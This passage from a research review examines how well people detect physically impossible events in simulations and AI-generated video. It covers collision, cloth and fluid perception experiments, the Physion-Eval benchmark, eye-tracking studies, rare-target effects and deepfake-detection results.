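These thresholds describe people looking straight at a single collision and watching for errors. In earlier experiments, O'Sullivan and Dingliana, in *Collisions and Perception*, tested what happens when people look elsewhere. Twenty people fixed their eyes on a red ball while, to one side, two green balls approached each other and then moved apart. The green balls either touched or turned back with a gap of 4 or 8 mm. Detection became less accurate as the distance between the collision and the point of gaze increased from 1.4 to 7.2 degrees, and accuracy fell faster for the smaller gap. Seven degrees is about 9 cm on a screen 70 cm away, so a viewer watching one end of a table on a monitor could easily miss an error at the other end.

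In a second experiment, 12 people looked for gaps between two white discs while other discs moved around them. The discs approached for only 150 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to move their eyes to the collision. Adding up to nine bright red discs did not reduce accuracy, but adding more white discs did, at least for the larger of the two gaps tested, because people had to search for the colliding pair. A pile of similar parts in a robot's workspace would presumably cause the same difficulty.

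The researchers told participants to answer "touched" whenever they were unsure. This set a strict criterion for reporting a gap, so the raw share of gaps that people caught probably understates what they could see. The instruction does not explain why accuracy fell with distance, because it was the same at every distance.

Another experiment in the series found that adding random spin can make a poor collision look good, because people expect to see spin but cannot tell how much there should be. Twenty people rated collisions between L-shaped objects. In the crudest version, the program treated each object as a sphere, which gave it almost no spin. This looked so unbelievable that O'Sullivan and Dingliana added a random amount of spin. Participants then rated the crude collisions nearly as believable as the accurate ones, and at higher speeds they rated the accurate ones worse. Almost all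 of them said the most realistic collisions were those in which the objects spun a lot afterwards.

### Crowded scenes and realistic pictures

Yeh and colleagues tested how much numerical error a game's physics program can contain before a scene stops looking believable. Their scene had brick walls, ten human figures, a cannon firing at 88 metres per second and two cars crashing into the building. They added a random error to every addition, subtraction and multiplication in the program, and raised the maximum error until the simulation began to break down. The limit was about 0.1% per operation for the program as a whole. Above that, bricks moved on their own and human figures flew apart.

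Below that limit, the largest errors were still far beyond the thresholds for two balls. Compared with a correct calculation, direction was off by up to about 150°, and the largest error in speed was more than 15 times the correct value. But the average errors were very small, and the largest errors in direction mostly affected bricks that were barely moving and lasted a single frame. Similarly, a large percentage error in a very low speed changes the movement only slightly. These results therefore don't show that viewers would accept a cannonball flying off in the wrong direction.

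These findings are also weaker evidence about viewers than they seem, because Yeh and colleagues judged the scenes by eye themselves, without a panel of viewers, and checked the result against numerical measures. Their experiment is better evidence that a scene can have more than one plausible outcome. A physics program can solve the same set of contacts in different orders, and no single order is correct. In one simple scene, with four balls and a hanging chain, changing the order gave a visibly different final arrangement from the same starting positions, and both outcomes looked physically correct. Someone who saw only one of them would have no way to know that the objects might have landed somewhere else.

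Generated video usually looks much more like a photograph than any of these displays. Meding, Bruijns and colleagues (2020), in *Phenomenal Causality and Sensory Realism*, tested whether this realism changes how people see a collision. They built on work by the psychologist Albert Michotte, who showed that when one shape touches another and the second moves off at once, people have a strong impression that the first made the second move. A pause at contact weakens the impression.

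Nine people each watched 800 collisions with pauses of 0 to 400 milliseconds and rated from 1 to 9 how probable it was that the preceding event had caused the second object to move. In some collisions, a plain disc stopped dead and a second disc moved off. Others showed the same simple motion with photorealistic billiard balls. In a third version, the billiard balls also moved realistically. The first ball rebounded slightly, and the second slid briefly before it rolled.

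People rated collisions between realistic balls with simple motion as less causal than collisions between plain discs, and rated realistic balls with realistic motion as the most causal. For realistic balls, realistic motion raised the ratings enough to offset a 100-millisecond pause, so that a collision with both was rated about the same as one with simple motion and no pause.

An overseer may therefore notice crude motion sooner in a video of convincing billiard balls than in a cartoon, but may miss a late response if the video also gets the rebound and the slide right. Meding and colleagues also reported that, before they compared the versions, none of them felt that anything was missing from the simple motion, and that they at first found the physically correct motion somewhat unrealistic.

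Their participants rated causation, which is not quite the same as physical plausibility. Twardy and Bingham (2002) similarly point out that the studies that extended Michotte's work did not analyse the physics of the collisions, so they did not show which physical properties people perceive when they see one thing cause another.

### Simple rules or noisy physics

Psychologists have argued for decades about how people judge collisions. They mostly study this by asking people which of two colliding balls is heavier. The balls' motion contains enough information to tell, and Kaiser and Proffitt (1984), in *The development of sensitivity to causally relevant dynamic information*, concluded from videotaped collisions that people can use it. The psychologist Sverker Runeson's view is that people perceive properties like relative weight directly whenever the motion specifies them.

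In *Understanding Collision Dynamics*, Gilden and Proffitt (1989) argued instead that people use two simple rules to judge which ball is lighter. The ball that moves faster after the collision looks lighter, and so does the ball that bounces back or turns through the larger angle. Each rule uses only speed or only angle, whereas the physics requires both.

One of their collisions shows how the rules can conflict. A ball travelling at 10 units of speed strikes a stationary ball twice as heavy. It bounces back at 110° to its original path with a speed of 4.6, and the heavier ball leaves at 20° on the other side with a speed of 6.3. Someone using the speed rule would wrongly judge the heavier ball to be lighter, because it moves faster. The angle rule gives the right answer. Momentum to the two sides must balance, and the sideways speeds are 4.6 × sin 110° = 4.3 and 6.3 × sin 20° = 2.15, so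 the second ball must have twice the mass.

Gilden and Proffitt showed 24 people a range of such collisions. People correctly picked the heavier ball 87% of the time when it struck the lighter one, but only 60% of the time when the lighter one struck it. In half of the trials, a screen hid the incoming ball until contact, so people could not see the bounce as a continuous movement. In those trials, accuracy rose to 94% when the heavier ball struck but fell to 42% when the lighter one did, as would happen if people relied almost entirely on the speed rule.

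In a second experiment with 12 people, accuracy was 83% when one cue stood out and pointed to the right answer, but 62% when both cues stood out and pointed to different answers. The extra information should have helped anyone who combined speed and angle as physics requires.

The rival explanation is the noisy Newton account, which Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths applied to colliding objects in 2013. On this account, people who apply correct physics to imprecise impressions of speed could make errors that look like the use of a rule. For example, suppose that in a head-on collision the striking ball arrives at speed u and leaves at v₁, and the struck ball leaves at v₂. Momentum then gives the ratio of the striking ball's mass to the struck ball's as v₂/(u − v₁), where v₁ is negative if the striking ball bounces back.

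Suppose a 3 kg ball moving at 10 m/s hits a stationary 4 kg ball. The first ball bounces back at 1.4 m/s, and the second moves off at 8.6 m/s. Dividing the second ball's final speed by the first ball's change in velocity gives the ratio of the first ball's mass to the second's, which is 8.6/11.4, or 0.75. A viewer who remembers the incoming speed as 7 m/s gets 8.6/8.4, or 1.02, and wrongly decides that the first ball is heavier. With the same faulty memory, the viewer would still correctly identify the heavier ball if the first ball were the heavier one, or if the second were twice as heavy as the first. This matches Todd and Warren's 1982 finding that observers of head-on collisions were reliable when a heavy object hit a lighter one, and otherwise improved as the difference in mass grew.

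The example works only because the remembered speed is consistently too low, which noise alone would not explain. It also fits off-centre collisions less well, because the sideways speeds are enough to find the mass ratio, so viewers don't need to remember the incoming speed. Gilden and Proffitt's observers still made the same kind of mistake with off-centre collisions.

Gilden and Proffitt (1994), in *Heuristic judgment of mass ratio in two-body collisions*, reanalysed two experiments by Runeson and a colleague and found that the two rules explained the basic pattern of answers. Runeson (1995), in *Support for the cue-heuristic model is based on suboptimal observer performance*, replied that those experiments mixed up several factors and varied too few of them to test either theory. He analysed a third experiment and found that observers used the component of velocity that physics requires.

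People probably simulate the physics of some collisions and rely on a short list of rules learned from everyday life for others. The random-spin result and the preference for collisions that gain energy are both hard to explain if people simulate physics at all accurately. But people handle simple two-disc collisions competently, with and without friction, which such a list of rules would not obviously predict.

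The dispute matters to an overseer because the two kinds of limitation call for different remedies. If noise is the problem, slow replay, a larger picture or a second viewer should help, since each gives a better estimate of the same speeds. If people use the wrong rule, they may make the same mistake however often they replay the clip. Training in physics may not help much either. Gilden and Proffitt describe research in which physics professors, like everyone else, had wrong first impressions of how fast wheels roll down a slope, although they could solve the problem with equations when they had time.

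### Cloth that moves like another cloth

Cloth and liquids have no single path or exit speed to check, and their correct motion depends on properties such as stiffness and thickness. For *Sackcloth or Silk?*, Aliaga, O'Sullivan and colleagues filmed seven fabrics, from burlap to sheer silk, draped over a spinning stool. They made a computer-generated copy of each fabric and paired every appearance with every kind of motion, making 49 combinations, so that a cloth could look like burlap but move like silk.

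Sixty-three people first matched each generated cloth to one of seven real cloths. Appearance dominated their choices for burlap, polyester satin and silk. Motion strongly influenced their choices only when the cloth moved like silk. In a second test, people saw a real cloth next to two generated versions and picked the closer match. One version was correct, and the other had either the wrong appearance or the wrong motion. For most fabrics, people noticed the wrong appearance more easily than the wrong motion. Viewing distance made no difference.

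The participants had a real cloth to compare with, could replay the videos as often as they liked, and knew that one version was wrong. An overseer usually lacks these advantages, and without them people would presumably miss more of the wrong motion. Video generators are also good at texture, which is the evidence viewers trust most.

However, the test did not include impossible events. Every cloth moved as some real fabric might, so the errors were like tea that is supposed to be thick but pours like ordinary tea. A cloth passing through the stool might be much easier to notice.

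### Judging water with and without the real thing

The largest of these studies, *Perceptual Evaluation of Liquid Simulation Methods* (Um, Hu and Thuerey, 2017), collected 48,800 judgments from 557 people in 65 countries. The researchers simulated two events that engineers had already filmed in real experiments. In one, a block of water more than half a metre high collapses into a tank with an obstacle. In the other, water sloshes in a narrow tank that rocks back and forth. Participants saw two simulations next to the real footage and chose the one closer to it.

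The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking items from paired comparisons. If two simulations have scores s₁ and s₂, the chance that a viewer chooses the first is

p = e^(s₁ − s₂) / (1 + e^(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. To check that the scores reflected the water's motion, the researchers showed the same six simulations of the collapsing water in two styles, opaque and transparent. If people were judging motion, the ranking should be much the same in both.

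When participants could compare the simulations with real footage, the scores for the two ways of drawing the water had a correlation of 0.97. When other participants judged the simulations without the footage, the correlation was −0.01. The way the water was drawn had apparently changed which simulations they preferred, although the motion was identical.

A correlation based on six simulations is imprecise, so the true value without a reference might be well above zero. The contrast is still a serious warning for anyone who asks viewers to rate generated water. Reviewers of generated video rarely have footage of the same event to compare with, and the result suggests that they could rate two clips differently because the water is clearer in one. When a reference exists, people can be useful judges. Um, Hu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Spot the Difference* that viewers' votes be used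 to assess the accuracy of simulations where the usual numerical measures have known shortcomings.

Scores of this kind rank simulations against each other, but they do not show how large an error has to be before people notice it. A simulation could lose a tenth of its water and still rank first if the others were worse. Um and colleagues warn that their scores are not absolute distances from the real footage and cannot be compared across studies.

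Water must keep its volume whatever shape it takes, but how easily a viewer could notice a loss probably depends on that shape. If a tenth of the water disappears from a straight-sided glass filled to 15 cm, the level drops to 13.5 cm, which a viewer could easily see against a mark on the glass. If a tenth disappears from a blob of water in mid-air and the blob keeps its shape, its width shrinks by only 3.5%, because volume depends on the cube of width. A splash has no level or fixed width to compare, so someone checking the video would do better to look at the water before it moves and after it settles than to watch the splash.

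## What viewers catch in generated video

In the experiments on falls, collisions and fluids, the researchers chose each error and knew its size. A reviewer of generated video doesn't know whether a clip contains an error, what kind it might be, or where in the frame it might appear. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) is the largest test of what people notice under these conditions. In one part, untrained viewers judged a mix of real and generated clips. In the other, trained annotators went through thousands of generated clips and recorded the errors they found.

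### Sixteen viewers and 12,000 judgments

The researchers started with 2,486 recordings of real events. Of these, 1,734 are third-person videos from WISA-80K, a collection sorted into 17 physical phenomena such as rigid-body motion, liquids and reflection. About a quarter of that collection had quality problems, so the researchers first removed clips with cuts, captions, animation or reversed footage. The other 752 are first-person clips, four to nine seconds long, from EPIC-KITCHENS, in which people wore cameras while working in their kitchens.

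The researchers then gave five generators the opening frame of each recording and a caption describing the event. The generators were three Chinese models (Hailuo 2.3, Kling 2.5 and Wan 2.2), OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 Fast. The researchers removed the sound and cropped every clip to the same shape.

The viewer test started with a sample of 1,500 of the recordings and used the 1,121 whose generated versions showed clear glitches. The clips were shortened to between four and eight seconds and their first 20 frames were cut, since a clip's length or opening might have revealed that it was generated. Sixteen people with no training watched a random mix, half real and half generated, and never saw both versions of the same scene. They judged whether each clip looked physically realistic, and were told to call it realistic if they saw no clear glitch. Together they made over 12,000 judgments,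 an average of more than 750 each.

Zhang and colleagues give Youden's J as a percentage:

| | Third-person | First-person |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers, Kling 2.5 (lowest of the five generators) | 24.9% | 48.4% |
| Viewers, Veo 3.1 Fast | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| Viewers, highest of the five generators | 37.1% | 61.8% |
| Best model judge | 19.1% | 9.8% |

Viewers did much better on first-person clips. Zhang and colleagues suspect that generators were trained on little first-person footage and handle a moving camera poorly. If so, viewers scored higher because the clips were worse.

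How well viewers noticed errors also depended on the type of event. In third-person clips, they were best at noticing errors in how rigid objects moved and soft ones bent, and worst with light and heat. In first-person clips, they did best when something was cut, broken or mixed, and less well with pouring and scattering. The weaker results for pouring and scattering fit the earlier experiments with water, where viewers had no stable shape to check.

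Scores also rose when the scene changed faster. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to bigger errors in fast scenes, but viewers may instead pay more attention to those scenes. The test cannot separate the two explanations because nobody measured the size of the errors.

### How the model judges compared

The researchers gave the same task to ten vision-language models (VLMs), including Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. VLMs take video or images with text and answer in text. The models almost always answered "realistic". Gemini 3.0 Pro judged more than 74% of the faulty third-person clips and more than 90% of the faulty first-person clips realistic. The models did worst on first-person video, where people found the errors most easily.

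Simple remedies helped little. When Gemini 3.0 Pro received ten frames per second instead of one, its J on third-person clips from Kling 2.5 fell from 13.7% to 8.1%. Letting GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reason at length before answering raised their scores by at most two percentage points.

The gap between people and models is real, but J probably exaggerates it. J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a judge that flags only a tenth of faulty clips cannot score above 10%, however well it separates them from fault-free ones. A judge that flags 10% of faulty clips and 1% of fault-free ones has a J of 9% and a d-prime of about 1.0, while a viewer who flags 62.5% and 37.5% has a higher J, 25%, but a lower d-prime, about 0.6. J uses only the yes-or-no labels, but each model also rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and those ratings could show whether the models would do better with a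 more lenient criterion. Anyone who uses such a judge without adjusting its criterion will still miss most faulty clips.

### Do viewers "reliably detect" errors?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained viewers "reliably detect" physical errors. The viewers scored clearly above chance, but their scores don't show that they are reliable enough for oversight.

The same J can correspond to many hit rates, depending on the false-alarm rate. For the lowest and highest J in the study, the next table shows the share of faulty clips that viewers would have caught at several false-alarm rates.

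| Sound clips flagged | Faults caught at J = 24.9% | Faults caught at J = 61.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 67% |
| 10% | 35% | 72% |
| 20% | 45% | 82% |
| 30% | 55% | 92% |

To catch 95% of the faulty clips, viewers would have had to reject about 70% of the real ones in the first case and 33% in the second. They were told to pass anything without a clear glitch, so they are unlikely to have rejected that many real clips. They probably missed a substantial share of the faults in every condition, and most of those in third-person clips from Kling 2.5.

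They missed these faults in a test that should have been fairly easy. Every generated clip had already been checked to confirm that it contained a clear glitch, so the scores provide little evidence about subtler errors. An error that no human noticed could not enter the data. A ball that falls with 60% of Earth's gravity might well have counted as glitch-free, or never have made it into the test. The claim that generated videos contain "human-identifiable" glitches has the same limit, because it doesn't tell us how many other errors there are.

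The effect of telling viewers to pass doubtful cases is harder to assess, because it raises the criterion for calling an event impossible, which could raise or lower J. Zhang and colleagues chose this instruction so that viewers would not penalize events that were odd but possible.

A defender could reply that these choices make *Physion-Eval* a fair test of visible errors. The researchers can count a miss only if they know the clip contains a visible error. Without the pre-selection, viewers would have lost points for correctly passing a faultless generated clip. It would also be unreasonable to expect people to notice errors too small for human vision.

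That reply defends the design well, but it makes the conclusion harder to support. If someone had already seen a clear glitch in every faulty clip, thresholds alone cannot explain why other viewers missed so many.

The AI company Reka makes a different criticism in *PhysicalRealismBench*, its test of model judges. Reka argues that comparing real with generated clips confuses whether a clip is generated with whether it contains a glitch. In the viewers' test, all of the generated clips were faulty and none of the real ones were, so someone who only noticed that a clip looked artificial, perhaps because the skin was too smooth, could have scored well without noticing any physical error. This would make people seem better at spotting physical errors than they are.

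Reka's own videos avoid the problem because they come in pairs that show the same simulated scene with and without a single violation. For generated video, a simpler fix would be to include some of the many generated clips that have no visible error. If viewers flagged those more often than real footage, they would be responding at least partly to the artificial look.

Another weakness is that the 12,000 judgments came from only sixteen people. People differed widely in La Scaleia and colleagues' virtual laboratory, so another group of sixteen could score differently here.

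### What trained annotators found

For the other part of *Physion-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues recruited 90 annotators with degrees in science or engineering. All completed six training sessions, and the researchers promoted the best 38 to senior annotator. Two annotators independently examined each generated clip with slow-motion playback. A senior annotator then reviewed both sets of notes and settled any disagreement.

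For each error, they recorded when it happened to a tenth of a second, what type it was, how severe it was and why it was impossible. In one kitchen clip, for example, they noted that a purple object flipped over twice with nothing touching it, and that a drawer closed by itself 4.1 seconds in. (Gemini 3.0 Pro also called this clip unrealistic, but it pointed to other moments and did not mention the drawer closing.)

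The annotators found at least one error in most clips from every generator:

| Generator | Third-person clips with an error | First-person clips with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| All five | 83.3% | 93.5% |

Comparing these figures with the untrained viewers' scores does not show that training and slow motion make people far better at spotting errors. The annotators worked only on generated clips, so we can't tell how often they would have reported errors in real video. Some of the events they recorded may have been odd but possible, and people whose job is to find errors in generated video have a reason to report doubtful cases. A senior annotator's review presumably removed some of these mistakes, but nobody tested how many. The two groups also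 saw different selections of clips.

Frequent errors can still be hard to see. Annotators found errors in 96.4% of Kling 2.5's first-person clips, a higher share than for Wan 2.2 or Hailuo 2.3, yet untrained viewers found Kling's first-person clips the hardest to tell from real ones. This could be because Kling's errors were less severe. Its first-person clips averaged 3.05 on a scale from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5 (clearly implausible), compared with 3.49 for Wan and 3.86 for Hailuo.

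In third-person clips, annotators most often recorded sudden changes in an object's texture or fine detail, followed by materials behaving wrongly, such as a liquid acting like a solid. In first-person clips, sudden changes in appearance were also common, as were objects that vanished, appeared or turned into something else. Errors in gravity, inertia or momentum were less common.

People are poor judges of acceleration, so the annotators may have listed few errors of motion partly because they overlooked them, even in slow motion. Generators may also be better at motion than at keeping objects intact, but Thozhiyoor and colleagues measured falls in generated video with less than a quarter of Earth's gravity.

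### Looking in the wrong place

Viewers who are looking at something else can miss an error that is large enough to see. When they miss an unexpected event this way, psychologists call it *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known demonstration, viewers counted passes between basketball players, and about half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. *Change blindness* is the failure to notice a change. It is strongest when a cut or a blink interrupts the view, but people also miss gradual changes in plain sight.

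Both are risks in generated video. Generators often change objects in the background while something more interesting happens in the foreground. In first-person clips, a hand or a turn of the head can hide an object just before it changes.

In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to see where 40 participants looked in such clips. The researchers took 40 real videos, half of physics demonstrations and half professional stock footage, and made a version of each with Veo 3.1. Every clip lasted five seconds. Participants first watched 20 clips normally and described each in a sentence. They then watched 20 others and said whether each was generated and, if so, what gave it away.

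Participants were right 66.4% of the time, and they mistook generated clips for real ones about as often as the reverse. With equal numbers of generated and real clips, that gives a J of about 33%. Participants judged the clips' origin rather than their physics, but the score is close to the 35.5% that viewers in *Physion-Eval* reached on third-person clips from a version of the same generator. Participants did better on the physics demonstrations (70.8%) than on the stock footage (62.0%).

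In one generated clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while one stick on the apparatus beside it turns into two. When watching normally, people looked mostly at the balloon and then at what was left of it. People looking for signs of generation spread their gaze more widely and spent more time on the sticks. In another clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. Participants who took this clip for real looked more at other parts of the picture than those who identified it as generated did.

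Shi and colleagues say this pattern explains why people missed the tennis ball changing colour. That seems plausible, but the evidence comes from a few example clips, and the cause could run the other way, because someone who notices the change will keep looking at the ball. A firmer test would be to vary the distance between the error and the main event and measure whether detection changes, as O'Sullivan and Dingliana did with their green balls.

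Participants' eyes stopped at significantly more places in a generated clip when they mistook it for real than when they identified it correctly. The researchers' explanation is that these viewers kept searching for an anomaly and eventually gave up. Telling reviewers where to look might therefore help more than telling them to try harder.

Telling people to look for errors did change how they watched, though. Their eyes moved farther between spots and stayed on each one for less time. An overseer who has to follow the story, or judge whether a simulated robot completed its task, views the video more like the participants who watched normally, and so is more likely to miss a faulty object in the background.

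### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists have found this repeatedly in visual searches, including simulated searches of luggage for weapons. Searchers who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target, and this stricter criterion accounts for much of the effect.

Signal detection theory shows how large that shift could be. Suppose a viewer has the highest J in *Physion-Eval*, 61.8%, and is as likely to miss a faulty clip as to flag a faultless one. When half of the clips are faulty, this viewer catches 81% of the faulty clips and wrongly flags 19% of the others, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.75.

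Now suppose that only 5% of the clips are faulty and the viewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The best strategy is to raise the criterion until the viewer catches only 21% of the faulty clips and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the good ones. The viewer is then wrong about 4.5% of all clips, compared with 19% under the old criterion and about 5% for someone who passed every clip without watching. The viewer now misses nearly four in five faults, even though their ability to see them hasn't changed.

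People usually adjust their criterion less than this ideal viewer does, so the real decline should be smaller. An overseer can also limit the decline by treating a miss as much worse than a false alarm. Airport scanners address a similar problem by occasionally adding an image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag, partly to keep screeners alert. Managers of generated-video reviewers could similarly mix in clips with known faults, which would also let them measure the reviewers' hit rate as they work.

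In *Physion-Eval*, annotators found errors in more than nine out of ten first-person clips from the five generators. As generators improve, errors will become rarer. A test in which half the clips are faulty, like the one the sixteen viewers took, would then overstate how many faults a reviewer catches in ordinary work.

### Slow motion, replay and reference clips

Reviewers of generated video can usually slow a clip down, watch it again, ask a colleague or compare it with real footage. Researchers have done little to measure how much each of these helps reviewers notice physically impossible events.

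The annotators in *Physion-Eval* had slow motion, training and a second opinion, so their results don't show which of these helped. Slow motion should help viewers notice brief events, such as an object vanishing for a few frames. It is less useful for spotting errors of speed, because viewers can't easily judge how fast an object should fall when the video is slowed.

In a follow-up experiment, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 90 people watch each clip twice before judging it (*Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*). The first batch of 40 people saw physics demonstrations and copies of them from Veo 3.1, and the second batch of 50 saw 300 clips from five generators. People first looked mostly where a computer model of visual attention predicted from the pictures alone, but during the second viewing they departed from that prediction and explored more informative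 parts of the scene.

A second viewing lets people check places they ignored the first time. The experiment could not isolate the effect of the second viewing on their answers, because participants gave no answer after the first.

A program using only viewers' eye movements predicted how realistic they found a clip with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for an automatic quality score based on the clip itself. The most useful predictor was how similar a person's eye movements were across the two viewings of the clip. The program predicts what viewers believe, which may be wrong, so it could not replace a check of the physics.

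A second viewer's rating probably helps, because individual ratings vary a good deal. *Ego2Act* (2026) compared people's ratings of 600 generated first-person videos of hands handling objects. One person's rating differed from the consensus of the others by an average of 15.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combined physics with success at the task.

The benefit of using several reviewers depends on how they combine their answers. Suppose each reviewer catches 35% of faulty clips and flags 10% of sound ones, so that J, the difference between the two rates, is 25%. If three reviewers work independently and a clip fails when any of them flags it, they catch 73% of faulty clips and flag 27% of sound ones, which raises J to 45%. If a clip fails only when at least two of them flag it, they catch 28% of faulty clips, and J stays at about 25%.

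Real reviewers would gain less from the first rule than this suggests, because they are all likely to watch the same balloon and would often miss the same errors. Asking each to watch a different part of the frame might work better.

The clearest measurement concerns reference clips, and its result is discouraging. In *NRG-Twins*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied static scenes in which walls, furniture or other rigid things slowly bend or slide as the camera moves. They showed seven people two copies of the same real clip side by side, with one region of one copy shifted by between 0.15° and 2.4° as seen from the camera. For comparison, the full Moon is about half a degree wide.

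People identified the altered copy in only 2 to 16 of the 42 judgments at each angle (5 to 38%). They could also answer that both copies were deformed or that they couldn't tell, so these low figures don't mean they did worse than guessing. But they usually missed the alteration even though they had a perfect reference and knew what kind of error to look for.

This result is compatible with the earlier simulated-water experiment, in which real footage did help viewers. A reference shows people the correct motion, which helps them choose between clips that are visibly different, but it does not make a tiny shift easier to see.

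In generated video, such shifts usually affect only a small part of the picture. When Fan and colleagues had a generator recreate real clips from a few of their frames, shifts of 0.6° or more covered about 1.5% of the measurable pixels.

Even so, the errors made the clips less useful for building three-dimensional models. When a program built a model of each scene and used it to predict frames it had not seen, its accuracy was 37.6 decibels for real clips and 32.4 for generated ones, so the squared error per pixel was roughly 3.3 times as large for the generated clips. An engineer who uses generated video to build scenes for a robot could therefore have a serious problem that side-by-side viewing would probably not reveal.

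### Newer generators

The generators in *Physion-Eval* date from 2025, and newer ones look better. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*, people rated ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 above Veo 3.1 Fast, Kling and Wan 2.6. These ratings do not show how many errors the raters overlooked, so a generator could rank higher because it makes fewer errors or because its errors are harder to see.

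Seedance 2.0 still made physical mistakes. In one clip, a robot gripper moves by the wrong mechanism. An engineer who knows the gripper might notice this at once, but most other viewers would presumably just see a gripper closing.

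## What deepfake studies add

Deepfake studies have tested many more people than studies of physically impossible events have. Zhang and colleagues had sixteen untrained viewers, while two of the deepfake studies below had more than a thousand participants each. Some of the deepfake studies also cover newer generators. But their participants judged only whether a clip was real or generated, so their scores may reveal little about how well people notice faulty physics.

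### A company tests its own generator

Runway's *The Turing Reel* (January 2026) describes a test of Gen-4.5, the company's own video generator. Each of the 1,043 participants watched 20 five-second clips, half of them real, and judged whether each clip was real or generated. Gen-4.5 made each generated clip in a single attempt from the first frame of a stock video.

Participants were right 57.1% of the time. They recognized 56.1% of the generated clips and wrongly flagged 42.0% of the real ones as generated. The difference between these two rates, known as Youden's J, was about 14 percentage points.

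The company concludes that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell the difference. It set the pass mark at 15 correct answers out of 20, and only 99 people (9.5%) reached it. Someone who tossed a coin for every clip would pass with probability

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 2.1%

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 answers right. Luck alone would therefore pass about 22 of 1,043 people. More than four times as many passed, so the participants as a group could clearly see something.

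Most of the 99 who passed may have been luckier rather than more skilled than the other participants. If everyone had the same 57.1% chance of judging each clip correctly, about 83 would still have passed.

The test is also too short to show that any particular person lacks ability. Someone who judges 75% of clips correctly in the long run would still fail it about 38% of the time.

Accuracy was highest for clips of people (58 to 65%) and was below chance for animals and architecture (45 to 47%). Earlier experiments found that people tolerate less error in human movement, which may have helped here, but viewers could also have recognized generated clips by an odd face or hand.

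### A hit rate that looks like a coin toss

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested people on silent five-second clips of one person speaking in public. The generated clips came from seven recent generators. An estimated 118 student volunteers completed 232 sessions of 30 clips each, some of them from two other deepfake collections.

The paper, subtitled *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, describes people's 52.6% accuracy on the generated clips as near chance. But this figure is a hit rate, and guessing would produce a hit rate equal to the false-alarm rate. People wrongly flagged 24.0% of the real clips, so J was 28.6%, about twice as high as in the Gen-4.5 test.

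Those two rates correspond to a d-prime of about 0.77 and an AUC of about 0.71. People therefore did about as well as the best of nine automatic detectors, which had an AUC of 0.697. Shykula and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers as evidence that people perform near chance, but generators have changed so much since then that the meta-analysis is mainly of historical interest.

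People's detection rates varied widely between generators. They recognized 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 as generated, but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3 made from a real opening frame, which is hardly more often than they flagged real footage. Three of the detectors still reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on the same LTX clips, so the clips contained evidence that people missed.

That evidence may have nothing to do with physics. All nine detectors had been trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on clips from a single recent generator, its AUC rose to at least 0.93 for three of the four commercial generators, although it had not been trained on clips from any of them. The detector had probably learned to recognize a statistical trace that several generators share.

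### Why the scores differ so much

Accuracy in other studies has ranged from chance to nearly 90%. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, surveyed 1,276 people in a setting that imitated browsing a news feed. Participants correctly judged 50.7% of silent videos and 54.5% of videos with sound.

At the other extreme, *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), also known as Video Reality Test, used ASMR clips, which are close-up recordings of actions such as tapping or slicing that many people find soothing. Ten annotators were right 87.5% of the time across four generators, compared with 70.6% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro. Working back from the published scores suggests that the human figures may rest on only ten judgments of generated clips per generator.

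*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) introduces a video collection called CharadesDF. Volunteers filmed themselves at home doing everyday things, such as drinking from a cup or opening a closet, and the researchers swapped the faces in copies of the recordings. A hundred people judged whether the videos were real or fake with 78.4% accuracy, while the 95 automatic detectors averaged 53.7%.

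In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people judged whether 36 silent clips of film scenes, historical footage and nature were real or AI-generated, and were right 60% of the time. They recognized 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those made from text alone. A different model made each kind, so the gap may reflect the models more than the techniques.

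The table puts these results on one scale. The last two values are twice the accuracy minus 100%, which equals J when half of the clips are generated.

| Test | Generated items recognized | Real items wrongly flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-feed survey, all media types | 38.8% | 35.4% | 3% |
| Stock scenes, Gen-4.5 | 56.1% | 42.0% | 14% |
| Film, history and nature | 57% | 36% | 21% |
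| Public speakers | 52.6% | 24.0% | 29% |
| Face swaps in home videos | – | – | 57% |
| ASMR clips, four generators | – | – | 75% |

Part of the variation comes from the test format. *Real or Synthetic?* (Klein, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) used a two-interval forced choice, in which an observer sees two clips in succession and picks one. The 36 observers reliably identified the synthetic material.

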